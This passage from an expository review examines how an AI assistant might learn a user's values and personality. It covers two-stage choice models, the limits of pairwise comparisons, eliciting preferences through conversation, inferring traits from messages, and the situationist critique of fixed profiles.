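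A weighted sum can reproduce some of these habits. Tallying, which counts the features that favor each patient, is a weighted sum with equal weights. Deciding by the most important feature is also a weighted sum if the weights fall steeply enough. With three yes-or-no features weighted 4, 2 and 1, for example, the first always outweighs the other two together. Thresholds on numbers such as years or dependents don't fit a weighted sum, and neither does a feature whose importance depends on another. Keswani and colleagues conclude that each person needs an individual model, chosen from a more expressive class than weighted sums.

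Their second reason for wanting such a model is trust. One participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. A neural network might predict this participant's choices well without easing the worry, because nobody could check how it reached its predictions.

### The two-stage model

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build heuristics into the model itself. In the first stage, an editing rule converts each feature into a contribution to the patient's score. The rule might ignore a feature, apply a threshold, or count each extra year for less than the one before. In the second stage, a fixed rule combines the contributions and compares the patients. If *h* is the editing rule for a feature, and *a* and *b* are the two patients' values on it, then

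P(A over B) = σ(sum over all features of *h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve such as the one in the Bradley–Terry formula. The weighted sum is the special case in which every editing rule is a straight line. For the person who asks only about having any dependents, *h* would be 0 for none and 0.5 for one, two or three, and the model would correctly leave the probability at 0.62 when B's family grows.

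The editing rule for one feature may also depend on the value of another. Describing Ruth's refusal to buy extras at a checkout would require such a rule. The size of the charge and the quality of the projects might matter to her when she plans a trip at home, but not when an airline adds the charge to her bill.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from five axioms about how choices should behave.

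1. The order of presentation makes no difference. If a person picks A over B with probability 0.62, they pick B over A with probability 0.38.
2. The probability of picking A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and for B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, some other possible patient exists against whom the person would pick the first with exactly that probability.
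4. The effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
5. A weaker version of the fourth axiom lets certain features, such as whether the patient has dependents, alter the effect of the others.

The first three axioms together imply that every patient has a single score and that choices depend on differences between scores. With the Bradley–Terry curve, for example, if A is chosen over B with probability 0.62 and B over C with probability 0.62, then A must be chosen over C with probability 0.73. Adding the fourth axiom makes the score a sum of separate contributions from each feature. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth allows those contributions to depend on context. The third axiom is a mathematical convenience that can't literally hold in an experiment with four features of three values each, which allows only 81 different patients.

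The second axiom excludes one of the habits from the interviews. A participant described comparing patients by years of life gained and considering dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and three patients would gain 20, 16 and 12 years and have zero, one and two dependents, respectively. The second patient beats the first, and the third beats the second, because in each pair the years are close and the winner has more dependents. But the first beats the third, because the first would gain eight more years. No set of scores can produce this cycle, so the two-stage model can't represent the participant's rule, whatever its editing rules are. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate their axioms, and they describe the model as closer to the process a person would like to follow than to everything the person does.

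Cousins and colleagues tested the model on choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected while studying whether people repeat their answers. Fifteen people in one study and 40 in another had judged pairs of kidney patients over ten days, which left more than 300 usable answers per person. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person on 70% of the answers and predicted the rest. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed heuristics from the interviews and made 1,000 choices each. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

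| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | .86 | .85 | .87 |
| Single decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |

For real people, the two-stage model did no better than the weighted sum. The difference of .01 in the second study is small compared with the standard deviation between participants, which was about .05. The design may have hidden part of the two-stage model's advantage, because patients in the first study had at most two dependents, and over that range a straight line stays close to a threshold. In the worked example, the weighted sum picked the wrong patient only when B had three dependents.

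The model clearly outperformed the alternatives only on the simulated choices, which came from the kind of rules it was designed to learn. This result still shows that it can recover such rules from answers alone. One simulated decision-maker gave a patient one point for having more years to gain than the other patient, one for having any dependents and one for waiting more than six years, with random noise added. The fitted editing rules correctly jumped at the first dependent and after six years.

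Cousins and colleagues think the main benefit for real people is the editing rules, which someone can read and dispute. In the model of one participant from the first study, past crimes hardly counted, going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. The model predicted this person's choices with an accuracy of .78, compared with .76 for the weighted sum, a difference well within the margin of error. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to believe the more detailed account, and nobody asked the participant whether it was right. Cousins and colleagues call for user studies to check whether people understand and trust such models.

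An accuracy of .90 is still far better than any questionnaire result in the last section, but the tasks are very different. Each prediction here followed hundreds of answers about pairs of kidney patients, and concerned another pair with the same features. A rule for weighing dependents against years of life has no term for a carbon charge. To build a similar model of Ruth's views on flying, the assistant would have to question her about flying, and then do the same for each new subject.

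### What a forced choice leaves out

Suppose Ruth wants to spend about 100 euros a year on carbon projects. Whether she wants to pay 20 euros on this flight then depends on what she pays on her others, and she can't express that by answering yes or no to one booking at a time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) show mathematically how much such answers can miss. They assume what they call internal pluralism, meaning that a person holds several priorities at once, each with its own authority, and that some are about a system's whole pattern of decisions.

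In their simplest example, a system has to give two equally valuable goods to two people, here called Ana and Ben. An egalitarian wants each of them to get one, but can't say who should get the first good without knowing who gets the second. If the second goes to Ben, the first should go to Ana, and if the second goes to Ana, the first should go to Ben. These two possibilities balance exactly, so the egalitarian's priority favors neither person. The same is true of the second good.

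If the person has a priority besides equality, their answers will reflect only that other priority. Say Ana is a relative, and the person gives equality a weight of 0.99 and family a weight of 0.01. Every answer will lean slightly towards Ana, and a standard learner will conclude that both goods should go to her. By the person's own standards, that outcome scores 0.01, compared with 0.995 for an even split. Flanigan and Si prove that more answers of the same kind can't correct the mistake, because a person who prioritises equality and one who doesn't would give indistinguishable answers.

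A priority that doesn't balance exactly can mislead the learner in another way. Suppose someone has two goods to give out and wants Ana to get 55% and Ben 45%. The closest they can get is one good each. But giving both to Ben would miss the target by more than giving both to Ana, so when they consider each good without knowing where the other will go, they lean slightly towards Ana. The learner again gives her both goods.

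These results assume that people give equal weight to every possible outcome of the other decisions. Real participants might instead guess what the system usually does, or remember giving the last good to Ana and choose Ben this time. Their answers would then show some trace of the egalitarian priority, though a standard learner would probably treat it as inconsistency.

The second problem is that a Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish conflict from indifference, even when each case is considered on its own. Suppose a runaway trolley will hit either a person's mother or a large crowd, and the person's priorities give 0.45 in favour of saving the crowd and 0.40 in favour of saving the mother. In another case the totals are 0.05 and 0. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the model predicts the same near-even choice, although the first person is torn between two strong claims and the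 second hardly cares. Flanigan and Si distinguish the cases by adding up the evidence for each option separately and keeping both totals. They classify the first as conflict, because the difference is small compared with the sum of the evidence, and the second as indifference, because the sum itself is small.

To see how common indecision is, they went back to the transcripts of the kidney interviews and looked for signs such as hedging, self-correction and statements of difficulty. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one such sign, and eight showed them in at least two of their three cases. One participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

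Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. Each simulated person had five priorities with random weights, and when undecided flipped a coin, followed the most important priority that favoured one candidate, or picked the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed that answers followed the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how much value its final rule lost, as a share of the difference between the best and worst available choices.

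| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small enough that many designers would accept them. The worst cases are more troubling for an assistant that acts alone, since its user may not be there to catch a rare but serious mistake caused by the learned weights.

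Letting people say that they can't decide removed the distortion and sped up learning. With a moderate amount of indecision, the learner came close to the true weights after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2, while forced choices left an error of 0.16 even when the simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. An answer of "I can't decide" helps because it suggests that the two sides are nearly balanced or that neither matters much. Asking people which reason applied made almost no difference. When indecision was very common, however, forced choices worked better.

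The simulated people always reported indecision honestly, apart from random noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might report indecision to save effort. The learner also chose each question to be as informative as possible, and learning from a fixed list of questions might benefit less.

### Asking for the rule in words

Flanigan and Si propose a method called priority-aware learning. The system first asks the person to describe how it should and shouldn't behave, and translates each priority into a mathematical function that scores whole patterns of decisions. It then asks the person to choose between pairs of options and explain why, adds any new priorities that come up, and reinterprets the earlier answers using the longer list. Ruth could state her annual budget, and the assistant would use her choices to find out how much it matters to her compared with, for example, a low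 fare.

This method still uses self-description, which learning from choices was meant to avoid, but gives it a smaller role. People name what they care about, which the kidney participants did easily, and their choices are used to work out the weights, which those participants could not give. Nobody has tested the method yet. Its weakest step is probably translating what people say, since "save as many people as possible" could mean doing so in most cases or without exception. It would also need another kind of question for priorities that balance exactly, like the egalitarian's, because their weight can't be inferred from choices between pairs.

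Language models make it practical to question people in words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a model writes its own questions as the conversation goes on. These can be open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. One topic was when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The method stores the conversation, which a language model uses to predict the person's judgments on new cases. In the experiments, these conversations were often more informative than instructions participants had written themselves, and participants found answering the questions less effortful.

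In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a model interview people about how a chatbot should respond in a difficult situation, such as a request for advice about abortion. The model kept asking what they would pay attention to in that situation and stored the result as a card describing one value. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation had become wiser, and these judgments linked the cards into a "moral graph". In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process had represented them well. This suggests that people accept the process, but it does not show whether a card predicts its author's next decision. A personal assistant could use the cards but would have to leave out the judgments about which values are wiser, because those come from the whole group.

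The role-playing study by De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti continued this work in 2025 by having GPT-4o write a narrative profile of each player. With these profiles, as with the stored conversations of Li and colleagues, a language model weighs one consideration against another, and the user can't see how. Flanigan and Si would use the language model only to conduct the conversation, and would keep the priorities, their weights and the points of conflict in a separate record that the user can read and correct. If Ruth's record gave low fares ten times the weight of her carbon budget, she could change it before the next booking.

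## The case for reading traits and values from messages

Every method so far has required Ruth to answer questions, and a record as detailed as the one Flanigan and Si propose might take her an evening. Her assistant already has years of her messages, in which she turns down invitations, argues with a landlord and chooses between hotels. Inference means estimating a person's traits or values from text like this, which they wrote for another purpose. Its supporters think it is both better than a questionnaire and less work.

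The main argument for reading traits and values from messages is that questionnaires encourage people to present themselves favorably. Each item requires people to judge themselves in general, and the flattering answer is usually obvious. A tenant who writes to her landlord about a broken boiler is thinking about the boiler, not about how conscientious she seems. Messages also contain details that a rating from 1 to 6 leaves out.

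People pose in messages too, particularly to employers and new acquaintances. A supporter can reply that Ruth poses differently for her boss, her sister and her landlord, so whatever stays the same across all three probably reflects her own traits and values.

### From word counts to language models

The oldest method counts words. James Pennebaker and colleagues developed a program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which has lists of words for categories such as family and anger and calculates the percentage of a text's words that belong to each. If Ruth writes 200 words and 6 are on the anger list, her anger score is 3%. When Pennebaker and Laura King compared students' scores with their answers to personality questionnaires in 1999, the correlations were mostly below .20.

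Social media supplied far more text. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), by H. Andrew Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the value theory) and colleagues, analysed Facebook messages from 75,000 volunteers. It searched for any word, phrase or topic that correlated with a trait instead of relying on fixed lists, and its predictions correlated with self-reports at .31 to .42. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used the pages that people had Liked on Facebook. Its predictions correlated with self-reports at .56, compared with .49 for friends who filled in a short questionnaire about the same people.

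Both projects needed questionnaire scores and data from thousands of people so that a program could learn which words or Likes go with which traits. A language model doesn't need such a sample. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave Facebook updates to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for Big Five scores without showing the models any scored examples. The models' scores had an average correlation of .29 with self-reports.

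That is lower than the trained systems had managed ten years earlier. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and four small open models the easier task of judging only whether a trait was present or absent in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. None of the five did better than the strongest older systems. The main gain was convenience, because anyone with a person's messages and a chatbot can now try to estimate any trait they can define, including people who want to use the result to persuade that person of something.

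### How a model turns messages into a score

A language model learns which words tend to follow others from a vast amount of text, including both people's messages and descriptions of people. If a prompt contains a user's messages and a definition of conscientiousness, the model produces a score that would plausibly come next.

Software first has to choose which messages to analyse, because a heavy user may have thousands of conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a system that analyses a subset of a user's real ChatGPT conversations and searches the rest for related passages by matching words, favouring recent ones. The system infers personality and values, along with routines, relationships and goals.

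The next step is to write a scoring prompt. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) includes a typical one that has the model list clues such as key phrases and tone, reason from them, and then choose a score from −2 to 2 or the answer "Nondistinguishable". Since a model can give different scores on different runs, researchers may run the prompt several times and average the scores. For values, they can instead have the model fill in the PVQ as it predicts the user would, and score the answers in the usual way.

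Suppose Ruth sends her assistant this message: "Can you find me a train to Lyon on the 12th? I know it takes twice as long. I can't face that airport again, and I promised Marta I'd be there by six." The scores in the table are invented, but the reasoning is typical.

| Cue | Possible estimate | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses a slow train over a flight | Care for nature, 5 out of 6 | She dislikes the airport |
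| She mentions a promise to Marta | Conscientiousness, +1 | Marta is strict about dinner times |
| She "can't face" the airport | Neuroticism, +1 | Her last flight was cancelled at midnight |

The rival readings are at least as good as the estimates, so the best answer from this message alone would be "Nondistinguishable" for all three. More messages could help. If half of all users care strongly about nature, and 30% of them would choose the train for a trip like this compared with 20% of other users, then one train journey raises the probability that Ruth cares strongly about nature from 50% to 60%. Three journeys raise it to 77%.

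The 77% figure depends on each choice being separate evidence. If Ruth is afraid of flying, all three journeys have the same cause, and the second and third add almost no evidence. An assistant that concluded from them that she would pay a carbon charge could be wrong, however many train tickets it had booked, but it could find out by asking her one question.

### How well the estimates match questionnaires

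Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested how much a chatbot's instructions affect how accurately personality can be inferred from its conversations. They randomly assigned 566 Americans to versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4. One version had instructions to rate the user's Big Five traits covertly during a natural conversation, another to get to know the user, and a third simply to be a helpful assistant. Each person sent 15 messages and then completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4 scored each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the results.

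*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) used guided conversations that were closer to an interview. Each of the 33 participants had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait. One opened with a question about whether the participant would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Gemini generated follow-up questions, and a separate model then scored all 20 transcripts. Participants filled in a 50-item questionnaire afterwards.

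In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model from Meta and a DeepSeek model on interviews with 555 American adults. The interviews covered recent emotional and social experiences and came from studies of how people adjust to difficult events. Of the adults interviewed, 518 had usable scores on a ten-item personality questionnaire with two items per trait. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and these scores was .27, for a single item about being lazy. The highest for a whole trait was .25, for conscientiousness, and some correlations were negative.

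Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, which is how much of the variation in questionnaire scores the estimates account for. The table's last column gives the chance of correctly placing someone in the top or bottom half on a trait, again assuming bell-curve distributions.

| Source of the text | Correlation | Shared variance | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided conversations, by trait | .38 to .58 | 14–34% | 62–70% |
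| Chatbot assessing the user, average | .44 to .45 | 19–20% | 64–65% |
| Facebook updates, average | .29 | 8% | 59% |
| Interviews about recent experiences, best trait | .25 | 6% | 58% |
| Chatbot getting to know the user, average | .19 to .25 | 4–6% | 56–58% |
| Chatbot as a helpful assistant, average | .11 to .13 | 1–2% | 53–54% |

The guided conversations may not really be better than the chatbot that Peters and colleagues told to assess people, because the correlation of .38 comes from only 33 participants. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about .04 to .64.

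Much of the variation in the table probably depends on whether the conversation touches on the trait. The experiment by Peters and colleagues is the best evidence for this, because the model, the number of messages and the questionnaire were the same in every version. A question about calling a friend after a long day is essentially a conversational extraversion item. The results at the top of the table are therefore closer to eliciting traits than to inferring them, even if the user doesn't realise the chatbot is assessing them. Participants found the assessing chatbot no less natural or pleasant than the one that was only getting to know them.

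Ruth's messages to her assistant are most like those in the bottom row, where the estimates account for almost none of the differences between people. She has sent thousands of messages, far more than the 15 used there, but Zhu and colleagues found that more text helped only up to a point. With 100 tokens (words or parts of words), most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 tokens the best were about .22, and complete transcripts did no better.

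Several things could explain why the interviews gave weak results even though people talked about themselves at length. Someone who describes a serious illness or trouble at work may sound anxious because of what happened, whatever their usual level of neuroticism. The models were also small or mid-sized, and newer ones might predict traits better from the same transcripts. The ten-item questionnaire is probably a minor factor, because even if its reliability were only .60, correcting for this would raise the best correlation from .25 to about .32.

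Other studies of personal talk have had mixed results. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues found that seven commercial models' scores of streams of thought and daily video diaries agreed with self-reports. Di Cursi and colleagues review a study of Chinese counselling sessions that found correlations of .3 to .5, and another of 15-minute interviews with 102 people in which most correlations were zero or negative.

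The studies disagree on which traits are easiest to infer. Extraversion had the highest correlation in the guided conversations and agreeableness the lowest. Di Cursi and colleagues found agreeableness relatively easy to infer and extraversion hard, and *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) reports difficulty with both. A designer can't keep only the traits that models infer well, because the list would change with the setting.

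Models' trait estimates are much more consistent than they are accurate. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the same interviews three times, an index of agreement between runs was at least .81 for every trait and reached 1.00 for conscientiousness. A system that shows Ruth the same score every time may seem accurate, but it could be repeating the same mistake.

A correlation also does not reflect errors that shift everyone's scores equally. GPT-4 tended to underestimate traits in the conversations that Peters and colleagues collected, while the models in the interview study gave far too many people high scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Before storing a score of 4.2 for Ruth, a designer would need to know what scores the same model gives other people in the same setting.

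### Values from a month of chat

Conversation might reveal values more readily than traits, since people often talk about what they want and what annoys them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested this with the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Twenty people, aged 20 to 29, chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved like a friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about everyday topics such as exams, gaming and dinner.

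The participants also completed the PVQ, and a language model answered the same items for them based on the chats. It matched their answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering 4 would come within one point half the time if people's answers were spread evenly over the six-point scale.

Yun and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa for each value, which compares agreement with what chance would produce given how often each answer occurs. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and large misses count more than small ones. We compared Ruth and Owen on the first four values in the table.

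| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to one | 48% | 76% | .33 |
| Care for nature | 37% | 70% | .26 |
| Keeping to rules | 14% | 57% | .12 |
| Wealth | 22% | 49% | .11 |
| Humility | 29% | 59% | .48 |
| Independent thought | 38% | 75% | .01 |

The median kappa for the 19 values is .26. Humility has the highest kappa, although the model was within one point only 59% of the time. For independent thought, the model was within one point 75% of the time, but the kappa is almost zero. Presumably most of these young people rated independent thought highly and the model did too, so its ratings were close but didn't distinguish one person from another.

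The overall correlation between predicted and reported values was about .58, as high as the best result from the guided conversations. But Yun and colleagues calculated it across all the values together, so part of it may come from priorities that most people share. For example, someone who had never met a participant could guess that they would rate caring for friends above dominating people.

The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from its training data. If so, a user who cares about religious custom or family duty would get a less accurate profile than one whose values are closer to the model's default.

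Participants could read the reasons for each prediction, and some of those reasons show how inference goes wrong. The model gave one man a low score for wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It gave another a 2 for national security because the subject had never come up, although he had rated it a 5 himself. Friends may never mention things they take for granted when they chat, so the absence of a topic is poor evidence about their values.

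Two errors concerned care for nature, the value most relevant to Ruth's carbon charge. One man had given it a 6 and the model gave it a 2. He had expected the model to infer this value from his interest in meditation, which is a difficult inference. A woman had given it a 5 and the model gave it a 2. She thought the lower score was partly justified, because she cared a lot about nature but did little for it. The PVQ measures how much a person cares, so her 5 was arguably the right answer, but an assistant predicting whether she would pay for carbon projects might do better with the 2.

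### Finding values in a text

A model could misjudge someone's values because it misreads what they wrote or because the text leaves those values unclear. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, studied how much human readers agree. After completing a short training and passing a test, 1,079 Americans rated how strongly posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. The study covered 5,211 posts, typically with six raters each.

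When the researchers compared two people's ratings of the 19 values in the same post, the average rank correlation was only .20. Everyone agreed that a post about disabilities other people can't see expressed concern for equality and not tradition, but some also saw a call for humility, while others saw little or none. For 8 of the 19 values, how much raters held the value themselves helped predict how strongly they saw it in posts. This suggests people partly read their own values into what others write.

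The measure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If two raters each see a faint trace of a different value and nothing else, their ratings have a slightly negative correlation even though they agree on 17 of the 19 values. The comparison between people and models is more informative than the absolute figures.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
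|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | .17 |
| Another person | .20 |
| The average of the other raters | .26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | .29 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual rater | .33 |

Epstein and colleagues adjusted the model using each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions. Each question was about how strongly a particular post expressed a particular value, and the researchers chose the questions people had disagreed about most. An assistant could use the same method to predict what Ruth would see in someone else's post. The method would not show what Ruth's own posts reveal about her, because nobody asked the people who wrote the rated posts what they valued.

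Software that labels single sentences has the same limitation. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested models on sentences from news articles and political manifestos. About half of the sentences expressed none of the 19 values. Models trained for the task scored 2.5 to 3.8 points higher when they could see the whole document, on a 100-point measure that counts both missed values and false alarms. Larger general-purpose models did not consistently benefit from the extra text. Adding short definitions of the values and explanations of how they differ helped every type of model.

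Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only label the values in a sentence, which its writer may not share. A journalist who reports that a city is hiring more police has written about the security of society, but may not care much about that value. If Ruth forwards an article about forests to her sister, the assistant would have to work out whether Ruth agrees with it, is mocking it, or thought her sister would like the photographs.

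At least one study has compared people's moral foundations scores with their writing. In *Moral Concerns Are Differentially Observable in Language*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021) collected Facebook updates from 2,691 people who had also completed the MFQ. Concern for purity showed most clearly in the updates, and concern for fairness least clearly. Idealism and relativism, the two scales of Forsyth's EPQ, are probably harder to infer from everyday messages, since people seldom have reason to tell a travel assistant whether moral rules hold for everyone. A system that stored idealism and relativism scores would need a similar comparison with users' own EPQ results.

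### Why feeling understood is weak evidence

After seeing their results, 13 of the 20 participants in the VAPT study agreed that AI can understand human values. Participants in the guided conversations rated the accuracy of their chat-based profiles at about 4 out of 5 on average, the same as their questionnaire profiles. Such ratings don't prove that inference works, because people also give high ratings to descriptions that have nothing to do with them.

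In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and promised each an individual sketch. He gave them all the same one, compiled largely from an astrology book. It described them as self-critical and wanting other people to like them, among other things. On average, the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, in which a description feels personal even though it is vague, mostly flattering and true of nearly everyone.

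The guided conversations may have the same problem. The chat and questionnaire scores correlated at only .38 to .58, so many participants must have received two rather different profiles, yet on average they found both equally accurate. People who rated one profile highly also tended to rate the other highly, so some may simply have been generous raters.

Yun and colleagues guarded against this better by having participants rate answers to questions about wealth, community and their own lives without knowing how the model had produced them. Answers based on their chats scored about 4.8 out of 6, and answers based on random values about 3.6. The chats had therefore added real information about the participants, although some gave the random answers middling scores because they were pleasant and general enough to suit anybody. In another blind test, 15 of the 20 participants preferred a chart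 of their own questionnaire scores to a chart of the model's predictions. A harder test would be whether Ruth could tell her inferred profile from a stranger's.

A convincing explanation can also change what people believe about themselves. The man whose 5 for national security became a 2 read the model's reasoning and decided it was right, since he never thought about the subject. He may have learned something, or he may have given up a value he holds because the argument sounded good. If the assistant shows Ruth a fluent argument for her profile before asking her to confirm it, her agreement is weaker evidence that the profile is accurate than if she had described herself first.

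Low agreement with a questionnaire doesn't prove the model is wrong, because self-reports also contain errors. One participant in the VAPT study realised she had misread some items. Another, who is Korean, thought her habit of choosing middle answers had made her seem less opinionated than she was. Questionnaires also depend on how well people know themselves. As Matšenas and colleagues point out, nobody can observe personality directly, so checking one measure against another is somewhat circular.

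Researchers can reduce this problem by also comparing the estimates with other standards, such as the judgments of people who know the user, or the user's later behaviour. Youyou and colleagues found that traits estimated from Likes predicted some outcomes better than people's own questionnaire scores, which is the best evidence that inference can sometimes add to self-knowledge. However, Di Cursi and colleagues describe a study in which 155 Czechs each wrote four short letters, and partners and outside raters judged the writers' traits more accurately than GPT-4 did. *Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan article on scoring personality from everyday speech and writing, notes that researchers don't yet know whether AI could predict relationships, health or careers better than self-reports.

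The natural test for Ruth's assistant would be to predict from her messages whether she will pay the next few carbon charges, then check whether she does. The result could depend on which messages the assistant uses. Yun and colleagues warn that a profile can record a passing state as a permanent trait. One of their participants was chatting with Day while stressed about exams, and a system that favours recent conversations would make her look more anxious in exam season than in August.

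## The case against treating a profile as fixed

A profile may correctly describe a student as anxious during exams and later as calm in August. Critics of fixed profiles think such change is normal. They argue that people's actions and judgments depend so much on the situation, and on how a question is worded, that a score without a context describes very little. If they are right, how much Ruth cares about nature varies with the situation, as her driving speed varies with the road.

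### Situationism

The psychologist Walter Mischel made the best-known attack on traits in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). After reviewing decades of research, he argued that trait scores rarely correlated with behaviour above .30. At that level, a score would correctly predict whether someone is in the top or bottom half for a behaviour about 60% of the time. He also argued that people who rank high on a trait in one situation often rank low in another. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had reported this in 1928, after giving children chances to cheat on a test and to steal money. Knowing whether a child had cheated was almost useless for predicting whether the same child would steal, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Social–Cognitive Approach*.

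Some readers took Mischel to mean that only situations matter. He objected to this reading in 1973, and decades later he explained that he thought researchers had been looking for the coherence of personality in the wrong places.

The philosopher John Doris extended the argument to moral character, most fully in *Lack of Character* (2002). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), he accepts that people behave in much the same way when a similar situation recurs, but doubts that compassion or honesty carries over to very different situations. In his view, most people have only local traits, such as honesty in the courtroom or moderation when eating at home. If he is right, Ruth's assistant can infer little from her generosity to her friends about how she treats an airline's carbon projects.

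In the experiments Doris relies on, small changes in the situation had large effects on behavior. In a 1969 experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% helped, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In a 1972 experiment, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. Researchers have had trouble replicating the dime result, although many other studies have found that mood affects helping.

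Laboratory emergencies may also differ from real ones. A 2019 study of 219 CCTV recordings of public aggression in three countries found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of cases. But on average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four of them intervened.

The helping experiments compared different groups of people, so they show that a situation can change how a whole group behaves, but not that it changes which people are more helpful than others. The 7% who helped despite the passive stranger may have been the most compassionate people there, who would have helped in any case. Hartshorne and May's results are stronger evidence against traits because the same children faced both temptations. But an assistant has to predict what Ruth will do, not how she compares with other users, so predictions from a fixed profile would be wrong even if a situation changed everybody's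 behaviour equally.

### Averages, distributions and if-then patterns

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein replied that a single occasion is a poor sample of anyone's behaviour, much as one exam question is a poor test of what a student knows. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, his main result was that reliability rose for many kinds of response as he averaged over more occasions.

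How much averaging helps depends on how consistent a person's behaviour is from one occasion to the next. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for Big Five states, such as how extraverted or conscientious someone is at a particular moment. These correlations give the share of the total variance that lies between people, so the other 67% to 82% is variation within the same person.

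Suppose the correlation between two single occasions is .25 and the differences between occasions are random. The formula for Cronbach's alpha, with occasions in place of items, then also gives the correlation between two averages, each taken over the same number of occasions.

| Occasions averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new occasions | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
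| 1 | .25 | .25 |
| 5 | .63 | .40 |
| 20 | .87 | .47 |
| 100 | .97 | .49 |

Averages predict other averages very well, so Epstein was right that Mischel's .30 underestimates how well traits predict behavior. But an average's correlation with one new occasion can never exceed .50, the square root of .25, however many occasions it includes. Ruth's assistant could use her average to estimate how many carbon charges she will pay over the next few years. Tonight's charge is a single occasion, and Epstein's reply concedes that traits predict single occasions much less well.

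The psychologist William Fleeson defines a trait as the whole distribution of a person's behaviour, so extraverts are people who act in an extraverted way more often than others, not all the time. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies in which Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher repeatedly asked people how they had behaved in the previous half hour. Questionnaire scores correlated at .42 to .56 with people's average behaviour, though both were self-reported. Yet behaviour varied more within a typical person than between people. Fleeson therefore accepts Mischel's point that people behave very differently from one moment to the next, but still keeps the idea of traits. A profile based on his account would store a range for Ruth as well as an average, but it wouldn't tell the assistant where in that range to expect her behaviour tonight.

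Mischel, working with Yuichi Shoda and others, addressed this by looking for a pattern in the variation. They observed children at a summer camp and recorded how aggressive each child was in several kinds of situation, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Each child had characteristic if-then patterns. One might lash out when teased but not when warned, while another did the opposite.

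An average hides such patterns. Imagine that Ruth pays the carbon charge on eight of ten flights she plans at home and on two of ten she books in a hurry, while Owen does the reverse. Both pay half the time, so they would get the same general score for care for nature. An assistant that knew their if-then patterns could predict each person's choices correctly 80% of the time.

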